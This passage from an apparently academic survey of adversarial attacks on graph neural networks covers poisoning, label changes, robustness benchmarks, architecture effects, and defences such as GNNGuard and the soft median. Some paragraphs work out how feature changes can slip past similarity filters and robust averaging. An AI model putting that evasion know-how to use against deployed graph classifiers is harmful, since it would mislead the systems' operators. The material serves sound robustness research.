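The altered links lowered accuracy by only two points when the model used weights trained on the clean graph. With weights trained on the altered graph, accuracy was 33 points lower even when every link was restored. Each node then had the same receptive field as before the attack, so the drop could only have come from the weights. This is clear experimental evidence that poisoning can affect a node without changing its receptive field.

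The result does not show how far a single attacker could be from the target. The changes covered a quarter of all links, and many were probably near labelled nodes, where they could strongly affect the loss. To measure the effect of distance, an experiment would have to confine the changes to nodes at a known distance from the target and from the labelled nodes. It would then have to compare the retrained model with several models trained on the clean graph, because random starting weights also change some predictions.

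Zügner and Günnemann tested an attacker who knew only the labelled nodes and a random selection of their neighbours, together 30 per cent of all nodes. When the attacker could change up to 10 per cent of the links, the GCN's misclassification rate rose from 16.6 to 21.2 per cent on Cora-ML, but only from 28.5 to 28.7 per cent on CiteSeer. The Cora-ML result agrees with the theory, since the training loss depends only on the region around the labelled nodes, but the CiteSeer result shows that access to this region is not always enough to raise the error rate much.

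The method also extends beyond node classification. *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (2025) uses meta-gradients against models that predict missing links.

### Changing labels

An attacker who changes only the training labels leaves all features and links unchanged. If the target's own label is not in the training data, the attack can therefore affect the target's prediction only through the model's weights.

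The linear surrogate shows how this happens. Let h_u be row u of Â²X, the mixture of words that reaches node u. Suppose the attacker changes the label of a training node u from class c to class c′. In the next training step, with step size η, the changed label raises target t's score for c′ by η h_t·h_u and lowers its score for c by the same amount, compared with the same step under the true label. This dot product is large when the neighbourhoods of t and u share many words, even if no path connects the two nodes.

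In a citation network, papers close to each other tend to share words, so the effect of a false label usually declines with distance, though it doesn't have to reach zero at any distance. A false label on a distant paper about the same subject can affect the target more than one on a nearby paper about something else. In later training steps, the other labelled papers of class c push the weights back, so with 20 correct labels per class, as in Kipf and Welling's experiments, one false label may change few predictions.

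Label propagation is a quicker way to choose which labels to change. This older classification method ignores features and repeatedly passes the known labels along the links. Each node's final scores are a weighted sum of the known labels, with weights that depend only on the graph, so an attacker who uses the method as a surrogate can calculate the effect of every false label without retraining. However, because the surrogate covers only influence along links, it assigns no effect to a false label in a part of the graph not connected to the target. A GCN trained on that label could still pass the error to the target through shared words.

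## Standardised benchmarks

The success rates in the last two sections come from different networks, targets and budgets, so comparing them gives little evidence of which attack is strongest. A robustness benchmark removes these differences by running many attacks under one set of rules. Jin and colleagues released DeepRobust, a library of attacks and defences, with their survey, but shared software is not enough because its users still choose their own conditions.

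### What a benchmark has to fix

The data split determines which nodes have labels during training, and a different random split can change which method performs best. Tuning sets the attacked model's depth, width and learning rate. The choice of targets matters because some nodes are much easier to attack than others. The benchmark must also specify the attacker's budget and whether the attacker can compute changes on the real model or only on a surrogate.

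Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2021) presented *Graph Robustness Benchmark* as the first benchmark for attacks on graph models. In *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) designed attacks for very large graphs. Ngo and colleagues re-tested seven attacks in 2026.

| | Zheng and colleagues | Geisler and colleagues, attacks on single targets | Ngo and colleagues |
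|---|---|---|---|
| Largest graph | 659,574 nodes | 111 million nodes | 169,343 nodes |
| Targets | All test nodes together, grouped by degree | 40 nodes: 10 with high confidence, 10 with low, 20 random | 50 nodes, chosen by margin and degree |
| Budget | A share of all links, or a number of new nodes | A fraction of the target's degree | One to five links |
| Attacker's knowledge | Graph and training labels | Everything, including the weights | Graph and training labels |
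| Weights after the attack | Fixed | Fixed or retrained | Fixed or retrained |

The budget rule alone makes a large difference. For a target with 100 links, Nettack's original rule allows 102 changes, the largest budget in Geisler and colleagues' tests allows 100, and Ngo and colleagues never allow more than five.

### The Graph Robustness Benchmark

To approximate the conditions of a deployed system, Zheng and colleagues train each network without the test nodes, then attack it with its weights fixed. A defender therefore cannot have memorised the clean test nodes. They call the attacker black-box because he doesn't know the model or its defence, but he has the training labels and can train a surrogate, which makes him grey-box in Jin and colleagues' terms.

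The benchmark has five graphs, seven ordinary networks, five defences and twelve attacks, of which seven change links and five inject nodes. A network's overall score is its weighted average accuracy under the different attacks, where the i-th most damaging attack has a weight proportional to 1/i². With five attacks and one run without an attack, the most damaging attack counts for two thirds of the score, so a defence cannot rank highly by resisting only weak attacks.

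To study the effect of degree, Zheng and colleagues excluded the 5 per cent of nodes with the fewest links and the 5 per cent with the most. They split the rest into three equal groups and drew test nodes from each. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, of ten networks, most of them with a defence, on the largest graph. TDGIA, an injection attack, was the most damaging of the five attacks tested on that graph.

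| Test nodes | No attack | TDGIA | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest links | 59.1 | 52.4 | 6.7 |
| Medium | 67.2 | 65.3 | 1.9 |
| Most links | 73.7 | 73.2 | 0.5 |

The group with the fewest links lost about 13 times as much accuracy as the group with the most. One undefended network lost 17 points on the group with the fewest links and less than one point on the group with the most.

Zheng and colleagues also observed that APPNP and SGCN, two networks that pass information over many hops, seemed more sensitive to attack. A wider receptive field would explain this, but the benchmark doesn't separate the effects of nearby changes from those of distant ones. Every test node is a target, so a fake node linked to one test node may also lower accuracy on that node's neighbours, and the total accuracy combines the direct and indirect damage.

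### PR-BCD and large graphs

Many attacks cannot run on large graphs because they store a table with a number for every pair of nodes. According to Geisler and colleagues, this table takes 1.56 gigabytes for PubMed, 115 gigabytes for OGB-Arxiv (a citation graph of 169,343 papers), and 49 million gigabytes for a graph of 111 million papers. Their attack, Projected Randomized Block Coordinate Descent (PR-BCD), avoids storing the whole table by considering only a random block of pairs at a time.

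Each pair in the block has a weight between 0 and 1, which is the probability of adding or removing that link. PR-BCD computes how the attacker's loss responds to each weight, takes a gradient step, and reduces the weights if their sum exceeds the budget. It keeps the most promising pairs, replaces the rest with new random ones and repeats. After a set number of rounds, it stops replacing pairs and refines the remaining weights. Because links must be added or removed entirely, PR-BCD finally draws several sets of changes at random according to the weights and returns the most damaging one, as *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) explains.

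PR-BCD's memory use grows with the size of the block rather than with the square of the number of nodes. However, it never examines most pairs of nodes on a large graph, so a stronger attack may exist.

Geisler and colleagues found that, when the aim is to lower accuracy over the whole graph, attacks based on the usual cross-entropy loss use much of their budget on nodes that the network already misclassifies. They replaced this loss with the hyperbolic tangent of the margin, which directs the changes towards nodes near the boundary between classes. With the new loss, changing about 2 per cent of the links in a graph of 2.4 million products brought accuracy below 60 per cent, roughly the level of a network that ignores links.

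The next table gives PR-BCD's success rate (%) against single target nodes on a GCN. Each budget is a share of the target's degree. For the retrained rows, Geisler and colleagues computed the changes with the model's weights fixed, then trained a new model on the altered graph.

| Graph | Weights | 25% of degree | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | Fixed | 38 | 65 | 96 |
| Cora-ML | Retrained | 46 | 79 | 97 |
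| CiteSeer | Fixed | 42 | 66 | 85 |
| CiteSeer | Retrained | 53 | 78 | 94 |
| OGB-Arxiv | Fixed | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| OGB-Arxiv | Retrained | 82 | 99 | 100 |

These results do not show that large graphs are vulnerable to attacks from distant nodes. On the graph of 111 million papers, the attack changes only the target's own incoming links. On the smaller graphs, it can change any link, including the target's, and Geisler and colleagues do not report how many of the changes were to other links.

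The retrained rows also omit attacks designed to account for retraining. *Poisoning × Evasion* later combined PR-BCD's sampling with gradients that pass through the training process, as in Metattack. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) warns that such attacks are harder on large graphs, because they must trace their effect through the training steps.

### The 2026 benchmark

Ngo and colleagues criticise the Graph Robustness Benchmark for omitting attacks on single targets, poisoning and the distinction between homophilous and heterophilous graphs. Their own benchmark covers all three on six datasets. It tests six published attacks, including Nettack and PR-BCD, and a simple baseline of their own. Of the other four published attacks, FGA changes the links with the largest gradients, while PGD adjusts a fractional weight for every possible link. SGA searches only a small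 subgraph around the target, and GOttack restricts the search to nodes in particular structural positions.

Ngo and colleagues randomly split each of the five smaller graphs five times, with 10 per cent of the nodes for training, 10 per cent for validation and 80 per cent for testing. For each split they try every permitted configuration of a model on the clean graph and keep the one with the best validation result. They train that configuration three times, choose 50 correctly classified targets each time, and attack each target separately. They test the altered graph first with the original weights and then after retraining. Each published rate on these graphs therefore covers 750 attacks.

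Each of the 453,461 experiments is one trained model. Tuning accounts for 354,501 of them and the attacks for 98,960. Compared with fixed settings, tuning changed misclassification rates by 5.2 percentage points on average, with individual changes ranging from −16.4 to +19.1 points.

However, tuning also changes what the benchmark measures. A GCN may have two, three or four layers and take the sum, mean or maximum of the messages from each node's neighbours. The model listed as a GCN may therefore differ from Kipf and Welling's, and its receptive field may vary between splits.

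### Undefended networks on citation graphs

The table gives the percentage of targets that a retrained GCN misclassified after one and five link changes.

| Attack | Cora, 1 | Cora, 5 | CiteSeer, 1 | CiteSeer, 5 | PubMed, 1 | PubMed, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 33.5 | 63.1 | 36.4 | 63.3 | 34.1 | 58.4 |
| PR-BCD | 32.8 | 63.7 | 34.3 | 63.7 | 29.6 | 54.4 |
| FGA | 30.0 | 65.1 | 31.9 | 63.7 | 35.3 | 58.0 |
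| Simple baseline | 15.5 | 34.7 | 16.3 | 42.9 | 9.7 | 23.2 |

Most of the gaps between the three published attacks are smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which is typically 3 to 7 points. Nettack's lead is clearer across all four undefended networks. With fixed weights and budgets of two to five changes, it had the highest rate in 36 of 48 comparisons.

With one change, Nettack's average misclassification rate over the four networks and three graphs rises from 27.76 per cent in evasion to 32.48 per cent in poisoning. Ngo and colleagues call this a relative increase of 4.72 per cent, but the difference is in percentage points, and the relative increase is 17 per cent. It comes entirely from the two smaller graphs. The rate rises from 26.65 to 32.56 per cent on Cora and from 26.06 to 34.79 on CiteSeer, but falls from 31.03 to 30.09 on PubMed. (These figures imply an evasion average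 of 27.9, slightly above the published one.)

Poisoned weights may not explain all of the increase. Ngo and colleagues choose targets that the first trained model classifies correctly, then test a second model. With new starting weights, the second model might misclassify some of these targets even without an attack, especially the ten with the lowest margins. Their published procedure does not include retraining on the unaltered graph, which would measure this effect.

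GraphSAGE, a message-passing network that handles a node's own state separately from its neighbours' states, was the most resilient undefended network. Across all three graphs and five budgets, Nettack misled it on 44.8 per cent of targets in evasion, compared with 48.5 per cent for GIN, the next most resilient. In poisoning, the rate was 48.0 per cent for GraphSAGE and between 53.4 and 57.4 per cent for the others.

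### Defended networks and a simple baseline

The baseline, L¹D-RND, uses no gradients and no surrogate. It chooses at random whether each change adds or removes a link. To add one, it randomly samples nodes not linked to the target and links the target to the one with the highest degree. To remove one, it samples the target's neighbours and cuts the link to the one whose neighbourhood has the largest total feature values.

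On undefended networks in homophilous graphs, this baseline had the worst average rank of the seven attacks. Against defended networks, it had the highest misclassification rate in 19 of 45 evasion settings and 18 of 45 poisoning settings. Against GRAND, a defence based on randomly dropping nodes during training, it was best in 26 of 30 settings.

Ngo and colleagues suggest that the defences are designed for optimised attacks and generalise poorly to simpler changes, and that links to hubs are especially disruptive. Another explanation is that they mostly computed the optimised attacks on an undefended surrogate, so these attacks may add exactly the links that a defence removes. The baseline's success therefore doesn't show how a defence would fare against an adaptive attack.

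The strongest defence on the citation graphs was GNNGuard, which gives less weight to links between dissimilar nodes. When the seven attacks were limited to one change, it misclassified only 5.01 per cent of targets in evasion and 5.92 per cent in poisoning. Over all budgets, defences reduced Nettack's average misclassification rate from 49.1 to 32.2 per cent in evasion and from 53.6 to 23.6 per cent in poisoning. Ngo and colleagues conclude that poisoning is easier to defend against, but in their averages for one change, nearly every defence has a slightly higher misclassification rate in poisoning than in evasion.

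### Heterophilous graphs

Chameleon and Squirrel are heterophilous graphs of Wikipedia pages. With one change, the average misclassification rate of the undefended networks was 34.0 per cent on these graphs, compared with 27.8 per cent on the citation graphs. With five changes, the rate was lower on the Wikipedia graphs, at 46.9 per cent compared with 52.2 per cent.

The attacks also ranked differently on Squirrel than on citation graphs, so an attack's rank on citation graphs is a poor guide to its strength elsewhere. On Squirrel, one change by PR-BCD misled an undefended GCN on 69.9 per cent of targets, and one change by FGA on 62.4 per cent. Nettack misled it on only 1.9 per cent with one change and 2.1 per cent with five. The baseline's rate with one change was 24.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 33 points between runs.

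On Chameleon, GNNGuard had a misclassification rate of zero because it removed every link. This prevents an attacker from misleading the network by changing links, but it also prevents the network from learning from them. The benchmark's measure does not reflect this loss because it counts only targets that the model classified correctly before the attack. On Squirrel, GNNGuard's average was 31.4 per cent. The evasion and poisoning tables give the same average and standard deviation to two decimal places, which may be a copying error.

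RUNG, a defence that reduces the weight of links between nodes with very different features, had the lowest average attack success rate on Squirrel. With one change and fixed weights, attacks misled it on an average of about 1.7 per cent of targets on Squirrel and 1.3 per cent on Chameleon. After retraining, these averages rose to 13.6 and 12.3 per cent. Even Nettack, which had changed almost none of RUNG's predictions on Squirrel with fixed weights, reached 6.5 per cent after retraining. Chance differences between trained models could account for some of this rise.

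In their appendix, Ngo and colleagues describe RUNG and GRAND as deteriorating on heterophilous graphs because the success rates of attacks on them fall. Lower rates mean greater resistance, as the main text correctly states.

### Conflicting results on OGB-Arxiv

Only three of the attacks and two undefended networks finished on OGB-Arxiv within the 120-hour limit. The table gives the percentage of misclassifications with fixed weights. Each figure comes from one split and 150 attacks.

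| Attack | GCN, 1 change | GCN, 5 changes | GraphSAGE, 1 change | GraphSAGE, 5 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | 36.7 | 58.7 | 40.7 | 71.3 |
| PR-BCD | 23.3 | 39.3 | 20.7 | 28.0 |
| Simple baseline | 16.0 | 36.7 | 16.7 | 34.7 |

GraphSAGE's advantage over the GCN on the smaller graphs does not hold under SGA, which misled GraphSAGE more often. Retraining made little difference for the GCN, and SGA's rates were identical in evasion and poisoning at every budget. This is plausible because five links are a tiny part of a graph with over a million links.

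Ngo and colleagues found SGA stronger than PR-BCD, whereas Geisler and colleagues found PR-BCD stronger on a GCN on the same graph. With a budget of a quarter of the target's degree and fixed weights, PR-BCD succeeded on 92 per cent of Geisler and colleagues' targets and SGA on 58 per cent. But Geisler and colleagues computed PR-BCD's changes on the attacked network itself, while Ngo and colleagues computed them on a separate surrogate. Geisler and colleagues' budget also exceeded five changes for any target with more than about 20 links. Both sets of results can be correct because the two studies tested the attacks under different conditions.

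### How the choice of targets affects the results

The 40 target nodes chosen by Zügner and colleagues include few hubs, because most nodes in a citation graph have few links and nodes classified with a high margin do not always have a high degree.

When Ngo and colleagues included degree among their selection criteria, misclassification rates fell by 9.8 percentage points on average. The fall was 6.9 points on Cora, 7.5 on CiteSeer and 15.0 on PubMed. It was 26 points for PR-BCD against a GCN on PubMed with three changes.

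Attacks succeeded less often on nodes with more links, which explains the difference. Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD misled the undefended networks on an average of 88 per cent of Cora targets with one link, 65 per cent with four, 50 per cent with eight and 6 per cent with 14. The corresponding rates on CiteSeer were 84, 60, 26 and 0 per cent. Among the ten targets with the most links, the average rate for each network and attack was only 5 to 28 per cent, even after retraining and without any defence. Earlier averages therefore mostly described poorly connected nodes and exaggerated the danger to well-connected ones.

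Ngo and colleagues' set has the opposite bias. The ten nodes with the most links make up a fifth of the targets but less than half a per cent of Cora. An average over all 50 targets therefore gives these hubs far more weight than they have in the graph, so separate rates for each group are more informative.

How well hubs resist attack also depends on the budget. If the budget were proportional to degree, the attacker could make many more changes at a hub, and the hub's advantage would shrink.

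### What a benchmark of indirect attacks would need

In every experiment that Ngo and colleagues describe, the attacker may change the target itself, and they do not report success by the number of hops between the altered nodes and the target. The simple baseline always changes the target's own links. The benchmark therefore does not measure indirect attacks. Its success rates probably reflect mostly direct attacks, since a new link at the target usually does much more damage than one elsewhere.

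Ngo and colleagues also ran feature versions of Nettack, FGA, PGD, PR-BCD and SGA against undefended networks on the three citation graphs. Nettack was the strongest, with an average rank of 1.52, followed by FGA with 2.56. Attacks succeeded on 94.9 per cent of low-degree targets but only 11.9 per cent of high-degree ones. These rates do not distinguish changes to the target's own words from changes to its neighbours' words, so they cannot be used to check the indirect success rates reported by Takahashi and by Mafi and colleagues.

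A benchmark of indirect attacks could keep the repeated splits and the groups of targets, but it would have to compare networks with the same number of layers L, because L determines how far away a node can be and still affect the target. For each target, it would select attacker nodes at every distance from 1 to L + 1 hops. At each distance, it would test both a random attacker node and the one with the greatest graph weight, since the two represent very different threats. It would also run a direct attack with the same budget for comparison.

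The simplest budget would be a small number of whole feature changes, for example one, five and 18 words on Cora, where a paper's word list averages about 18 words. Tests on links would also need to forbid the attacker from attaching a link to the target or adding any link that shortens the attacker's distance to it.

With fixed weights, changing features L + 1 hops from the target must have a success rate of zero in an ordinary message-passing network with L layers. Any success would mean there was an error in the distances or the software, as may have happened in Takahashi's tests. With retraining, the benchmark would train two models from the same starting weights, one on the clean graph and one on the altered graph. An attack would count as a success only if the clean model classified the target correctly and the altered model did not. Repeating this with several starting weights would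 show how much of the effect depends on chance.

The benchmark would also have to record the attacker node's distance from the nearest labelled node. If that distance exceeds L hops, changing the attacker's features cannot affect the learned weights, which gives a second test where the measured effect should be zero. If a labelled node is within L hops of the attacker but the target is not, the attack's gradient is zero when the weights are held fixed, so the attacker would need gradients that pass through training, as in Metattack.

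Using five splits, three training runs, 50 targets and four distances, with one attacker node at each distance, would require 3,000 retrained models per attack for each budget. Five budgets would require 15,000, about 15 per cent of the number that Ngo and colleagues trained to evaluate their attacks.

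## Comparisons across architectures and defences

Architectures differ mainly in the graph factor of the influence formula, which depends on the positions of the attacker node and the target in the graph. Most defences reduce the weight of suspicious links. This gives little protection when an altered node two hops away affects the target through an unaltered neighbour.

### Depth, skip connections and PageRank-style propagation

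Suppose every node has four links, the graph has no cycles and the network has no ReLU. The table gives the weight of one node's features in the target's scores, by that node's distance from the target. In each row, the weights of all nodes in the graph add up to 1.

| Network | Target itself | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, two layers | 0.200 | 0.080 | 0.040 | 0 | 0 |
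| GCN, three layers | 0.104 | 0.080 | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0 |
| GCN, four layers | 0.085 | 0.051 | 0.026 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| Average of layers one to four | 0.147 | 0.103 | 0.022 | 0.004 | 0.0004 |
| PageRank-style, restart probability 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.054 | 0.013 | 0.003 | 0.0008 |

Going from two layers to four lowers the weight of a node two hops away by 36 per cent. The weight of a node at the edge of the receptive field falls by a factor of five with each added layer, which fits the falling success rates Takahashi found there.

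The fourth row shows a simple version of the skip connections in a jumping knowledge network (JKNet), which combines the outputs of all layers. Averaging the layers gives much more weight to the target and its direct neighbours than the plain four-layer GCN does, and slightly less to a node two hops away, so skip connections do not make a distant attacker stronger in this example.

APPNP, a network with PageRank-style propagation, first computes scores for each node from that node's own features, then spreads the scores along the links. The weights it uses for spreading are

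α Σ_k (1 − α)ᵏ Âᵏ, summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

Here α is the probability that a random walk restarts at the target. In practice the sum stops after a fixed number of steps, which sets the network's reach. With α = 0.15, a node two hops away has a third of the weight it has in a two-layer GCN. But nodes more than two hops away together have 40 per cent of the total weight, and none in a two-layer GCN. PageRank-style propagation therefore weakens a single attacker two hops away but gives some power to an attacker who controls many distant nodes.

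APPNP also removes an obstacle for the attacker, since in a GCN an inactive hidden unit at an intermediate node can block a change on its way to the target. APPNP applies its non-linear functions before it spreads the scores, so any change in the attacker node's scores reaches the target, scaled by that node's weight.

### Learned attention and sampled neighbours

A graph attention network (GAT) replaces the GCN's fixed weights with learned ones. The network computes an attention score for each neighbour from that neighbour's state and the receiving node's state, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Training could therefore lead the network to give misleading neighbours less weight, which a GCN cannot do. However, the weights also depend on features that the attacker controls.

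Suppose an intermediate node in a GAT averages over itself and 100 neighbours, one of which is the attacker node. If all attention scores are equal, the attacker node's weight is 1/101, or about 0.01. If the attacker can choose features that raise its score by 5, its weight becomes e⁵/(e⁵ + 100), or about 0.60. Having many neighbours therefore strongly protects a node in a GCN, but protects it much less in a GAT if the attacker can raise its own node's attention score relative to the others.

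GraphSAGE can limit the computation needed for large neighbourhoods by sampling a few neighbours at each layer. If it samples 10 of an intermediate node's 100 neighbours and averages them, the attacker node is sampled only one time in ten, but then has a weight of 1/10 instead of 1/100. Its average influence is the same as without sampling. However, an attack that would never work against the full average may occasionally succeed because of the larger weight, and repeated predictions for the same target may disagree.

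GraphSAGE has separate weights for a node's own state, so it can also learn during training to depend less on neighbours in general. This may explain its resilience on the small citation graphs in Ngo and colleagues' benchmark.

### Added links and a global node

Some methods add links to help distant information reach a node, and these links also help an attacker. In the graph where every node has four links, a node two hops from the target has a weight of 0.040 in a two-layer GCN. Adding a link between the two raises this to 0.089. Linking the target to a node three hops away raises that node's weight from zero to 0.056.

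A global node, linked to every node in the graph, puts all nodes within two hops of each other. In an ordinary GCN this gives a distant attacker almost no power, because the global node averages over the whole graph. In Cora, which has 2,708 papers, the path through the global node has a weight of about 0.00006 if the target and the attacker node each have four original links. With a margin of 0.6 and a weight difference of 1.5 per word, as in the earlier example, the attacker would need to flip about 6,500 words, but Cora's vocabulary has only 1,433. A global node with learned attention does not have this protection, since it can give one node far more weight than the average.

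### Graph transformers

In a graph transformer with global attention, every node attends to every other node, linked or not, so the L-hop bound does not apply. Attention alone ignores the graph's structure, so most graph transformers add positional encodings, which are numbers that describe where a node is in the graph or how two nodes are related. Through these encodings, links can also affect distant nodes.

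*Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (Foth, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) presents attacks on links for five graph transformers. One of them, Graphormer, adjusts the attention between two nodes by a learned amount that depends on the length of the shortest path between them. If an attacker links the two ends of a ten-node path, the distance between them falls from nine to one, and the distances between many other pairs also change. This alters the attention between nodes the attacker never touched.

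The Spectral Attention Network (SAN) and GPS compute positional encodings from eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix computed from all links and degrees, so changing one link can alter the encodings of many nodes. GRIT uses random-walk probabilities between nodes. Polynormer has no positional encodings and applies local attention layers followed by global ones.

SAN limits the attention that a node gives to nodes it is not linked to. In each layer, the node itself and its linked nodes share a fraction 1/(1 + γ) of the attention, and all other nodes share γ/(1 + γ), where γ is a fixed setting. If γ is 0.1, the unlinked nodes together receive 9 per cent. This limits how much a distant node can contribute through attention in one layer, but not how much changed links can affect the positional encodings.

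PR-BCD follows gradients with respect to fractional link weights, so it does not work directly on Graphormer, whose whole-number path lengths do not change smoothly. Foth and colleagues solved this by giving a link with weight p a length of 1/p, so a link with weight 0.1 counts as ten steps. For path lengths between two whole numbers, they interpolated between the attention adjustments learned for those two numbers. For models that use eigenvectors, they estimated the effect of each link change with a first-order formula. These attacks are adaptive, meaning they take account of how each model works.

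Foth and colleagues' main test on node classification used CLUSTER, a set of artificial graphs with 117 nodes on average. Each graph has six clusters with one labelled node in each, and the model must assign every node to its cluster. At small attack budgets, the transformers were consistently more robust than the message-passing networks, including two attention networks, although they were also more accurate before the attack. In the strongest attacks, most of the changed links were attached to labelled nodes. Each labelled node provides information for its whole cluster, so changing its links can cause many other nodes to be misclassified. The attacks were much weaker when they could not change these links.

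The transformers did worse on two fake-news datasets. Each graph shows how one news story spread, with a node for each user who retweeted it, and the model must classify the story as real or fake. The attacker adds users from other stories, together with their real features. Changing 2 per cent of the links halved the accuracy of some models. The average graph has 58 nodes in one dataset and 131 in the other, so this budget amounts to roughly one to three added users. The GCN was considerably more robust than some of the transformers, while SAN was surprisingly robust on both datasets.

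Foth and colleagues conclude that neither kind of architecture is generally more robust under ordinary training. Their experiments do not measure how strongly a distant node's features affect a target node. The attacks changed links or added nodes, and in the fake-news task the model combines all nodes into one prediction, so there is no single target from which to measure distance.

### Using the same attack on different architectures

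An attacker who does not know which network a system uses might compute the attack on a GCN and hope it transfers. Mafi and colleagues tested this with SepAttack by computing feature changes for a two-layer GCN, then applying them unaltered to GAT, GraphSAGE, APPNP and JKNet. The total change, spread over all nodes, had a Euclidean length of 10. Their transfer ratio is the fall in accuracy on the new network divided by the fall on the GCN.

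On two graphs with continuous features, the ratio was 97.5 to 101.6 per cent for Cora-ML and 99.5 to 103.8 per cent for PubMed. The GCN itself lost 57.4 points of accuracy on Cora-ML and 43.7 on PubMed. Mafi and colleagues attribute the near-perfect transfer to the two factors of their separation principle. The first factor, the distribution of changes over nodes, depends only on degree, so it is the same for every network. For the second, they argue that networks trained on the same continuous features are most sensitive to broadly the same pattern of feature changes.

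The networks may also have had similar accuracy because the attack was so strong that they all did about as badly as they could. It left the GCN with 42.4 per cent accuracy on PubMed, which has only three classes. A network that gave every paper the same label could score almost as well. If SepAttack pushes most nodes into one class, different networks will have similar accuracy even if their weights have little in common. A test with smaller changes could distinguish the two explanations.

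Transfer was much weaker on graphs with binary features. The table gives the transfer ratios in per cent and the fall in accuracy on the original GCN in percentage points. PGD takes 40 gradient steps, while FGM takes one.

| Dataset | Attack | GAT | GraphSAGE | APPNP | JKNet | Fall on the GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | SepAttack | 50 | 27 | 52 | 73 | 17.2 |
| Cora | PGD | 79 | 75 | 76 | 92 | 23.0 |
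| Cora | FGM | 77 | 70 | 70 | 91 | 16.0 |
| CiteSeer | SepAttack | 22 | 31 | 20 | 43 | 12.5 |
| CiteSeer | PGD | 66 | 77 | 64 | 88 | 24.1 |
| CiteSeer | FGM | 63 | 75 | 57 | 86 | 18.1 |

Mafi and colleagues give SepAttack's range as 21 to 69 per cent in their text, but their detailed results run from 20 to 73 per cent. They attribute the lower ratios to differences in the networks' most sensitive feature patterns. In a further test that supports the importance of this pattern, they replaced it with a random one but kept the distribution over nodes, and the GCN lost at most 0.1 points on any of the four graphs.

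The gradient attacks PGD and FGM may transfer better than SepAttack because they can choose different words for different nodes. SepAttack applies the same pattern everywhere, so the whole attack weakens if that pattern does not suit the new network. This explanation is more likely than the paper's, which is that PGD and FGM re-optimise at each step, because FGM takes only one step.

These experiments altered every node, including the test nodes, so they do not measure how well an indirect attack transfers. In an attack on a single target, the best distribution of the budget over nodes would no longer be the same for every architecture, because it follows each node's weight in the target's scores, which the first table shows depends on the network. An attacker who planned with a two-layer GCN would give no budget to nodes three hops away, even though changing them would affect APPNP's scores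 for the target.

### Removing links between dissimilar nodes

Attacks on homophilous graphs tend to link nodes with little in common, so many defences compare the two ends of each link. GCN-Jaccard does this before training. For each link between two papers, it divides the number of words they share by the number that occur in either, and removes the link if the result is at or below a threshold. With a threshold of zero, it removes only links between papers that share no words.

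GNNGuard makes a similar comparison in every layer, using the cosine similarity of the nodes' current representations. This is 1 if two representations point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. GNNGuard removes links with a similarity below 0.1 and weights the remaining links by their similarity.

These filters can stop an indirect attack that adds links. If an attacker links one of the target's neighbours to a paper from a different field, the filter compares the two papers and can remove the link, just as it can with a link added to the target.

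Defences that remove links between dissimilar nodes, such as GNNGuard and GCN-Jaccard, are much less effective against an attacker who changes words and keeps an existing link. Suppose the attacker node and the target's neighbour are papers with 18 words each, four of which they share. Their cosine similarity is 4/18, or 0.22. If the attacker adds five words that the neighbour lacks, the similarity falls only to 0.20. The attacker could add 70 such words in total before GNNGuard's first layer removed the link. GCN-Jaccard with a threshold of zero would keep the link as long as the papers shared at least one word. An attacker could also copy some of the neighbour's words to keep the similarity high.

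Once the change has reached the neighbour, the filter compares the neighbour with the target. The neighbour's representation still comes mostly from its own features, so it will usually be similar enough to the target's to pass. The filter therefore has one good chance to stop the attack, at the link between the attacker node and the neighbour, and a moderate change to the attacker node's words can get past it.

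Filtering can even increase the attacker's influence. In the graph where every node has four links, a node two hops from the target has a weight of 0.040. If GCN-Jaccard removes two of the intermediate node's other links, the weight rises to 0.067, because the intermediate node now averages the attacker node's words with those of fewer nodes.

The assumption that attacks link dissimilar nodes also fails on heterophilous graphs. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *GJDNet* that attacks tend to reverse a graph's usual pattern of links, adding links between dissimilar nodes in homophilous graphs and between similar nodes in heterophilous ones. A similarity filter would keep the added links between similar nodes.

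The GJDNet defence makes several learned projections of each node's features and compares neighbours separately in each. A neighbour that looks unusual in one projection loses influence there, but not necessarily in the others. GJDNet also gives each class a spherical region and treats a node whose final representation lies outside every region as ambiguous or possibly under attack. The neighbour comparison is also weak against small changes from two hops away. The spherical regions could still help, because they test the target's final representation wherever the disturbance came from, but an attacker can try to move that representation into the wrong class's region.

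### Robust averaging

Robust averaging keeps all the links but reduces the effect of outliers. The soft median, a successor to the soft medoid, finds the median of the neighbours' values for each hidden unit. It then gives each neighbour a weight that falls exponentially with its distance from this median. The soft median changes smoothly enough for the network to train with gradients, unlike an ordinary median.

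Suppose an intermediate node combines five values. Four are 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and the attacker controls the fifth. Before the attack, the fifth value and the average are both 1.0. The table shows the result after the attack, with the soft median's distance scale set to 1.

| Attacker's value | Ordinary average | Soft median |
|---|---|---|
| −4.0 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

The soft median almost completely removes the large change but lets through about 70 per cent of the small one. The resulting value of 0.93 then looks quite normal among the target's other inputs. Robust averaging should therefore stop a large change two hops away but not a small one, which may be enough to change the target's classification if its margin is small. It also needs most of the inputs at the intermediate node to be unaltered, so it offers less protection if the attacker controls several of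 them.

RUNG, which reduces the weight of links between very different nodes, faces the same difficulty with small changes that pass through an unaltered neighbour.

The version of the soft median examined in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* also changes which nodes count as neighbours. Before averaging, it computes PageRank-style weights with a restart probability of 0.15 and keeps the 64 largest for each node. In the graph with four links per node, 53 nodes lie within three hops of the target, counting the target, so all of them are among the 64. A node two hops away then contributes directly to the target's average. A large change to that node is therefore also compared with other nodes' values at the target, but information can also travel up to four hops in a single layer.

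### Re-testing defences with adaptive attacks

Defences often do well in tests because the attack was designed for a different model, which may partly explain GNNGuard's good scores in Ngo and colleagues' benchmark. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* describes a stricter test, in which the attacker knows the model, its weights and the defence.

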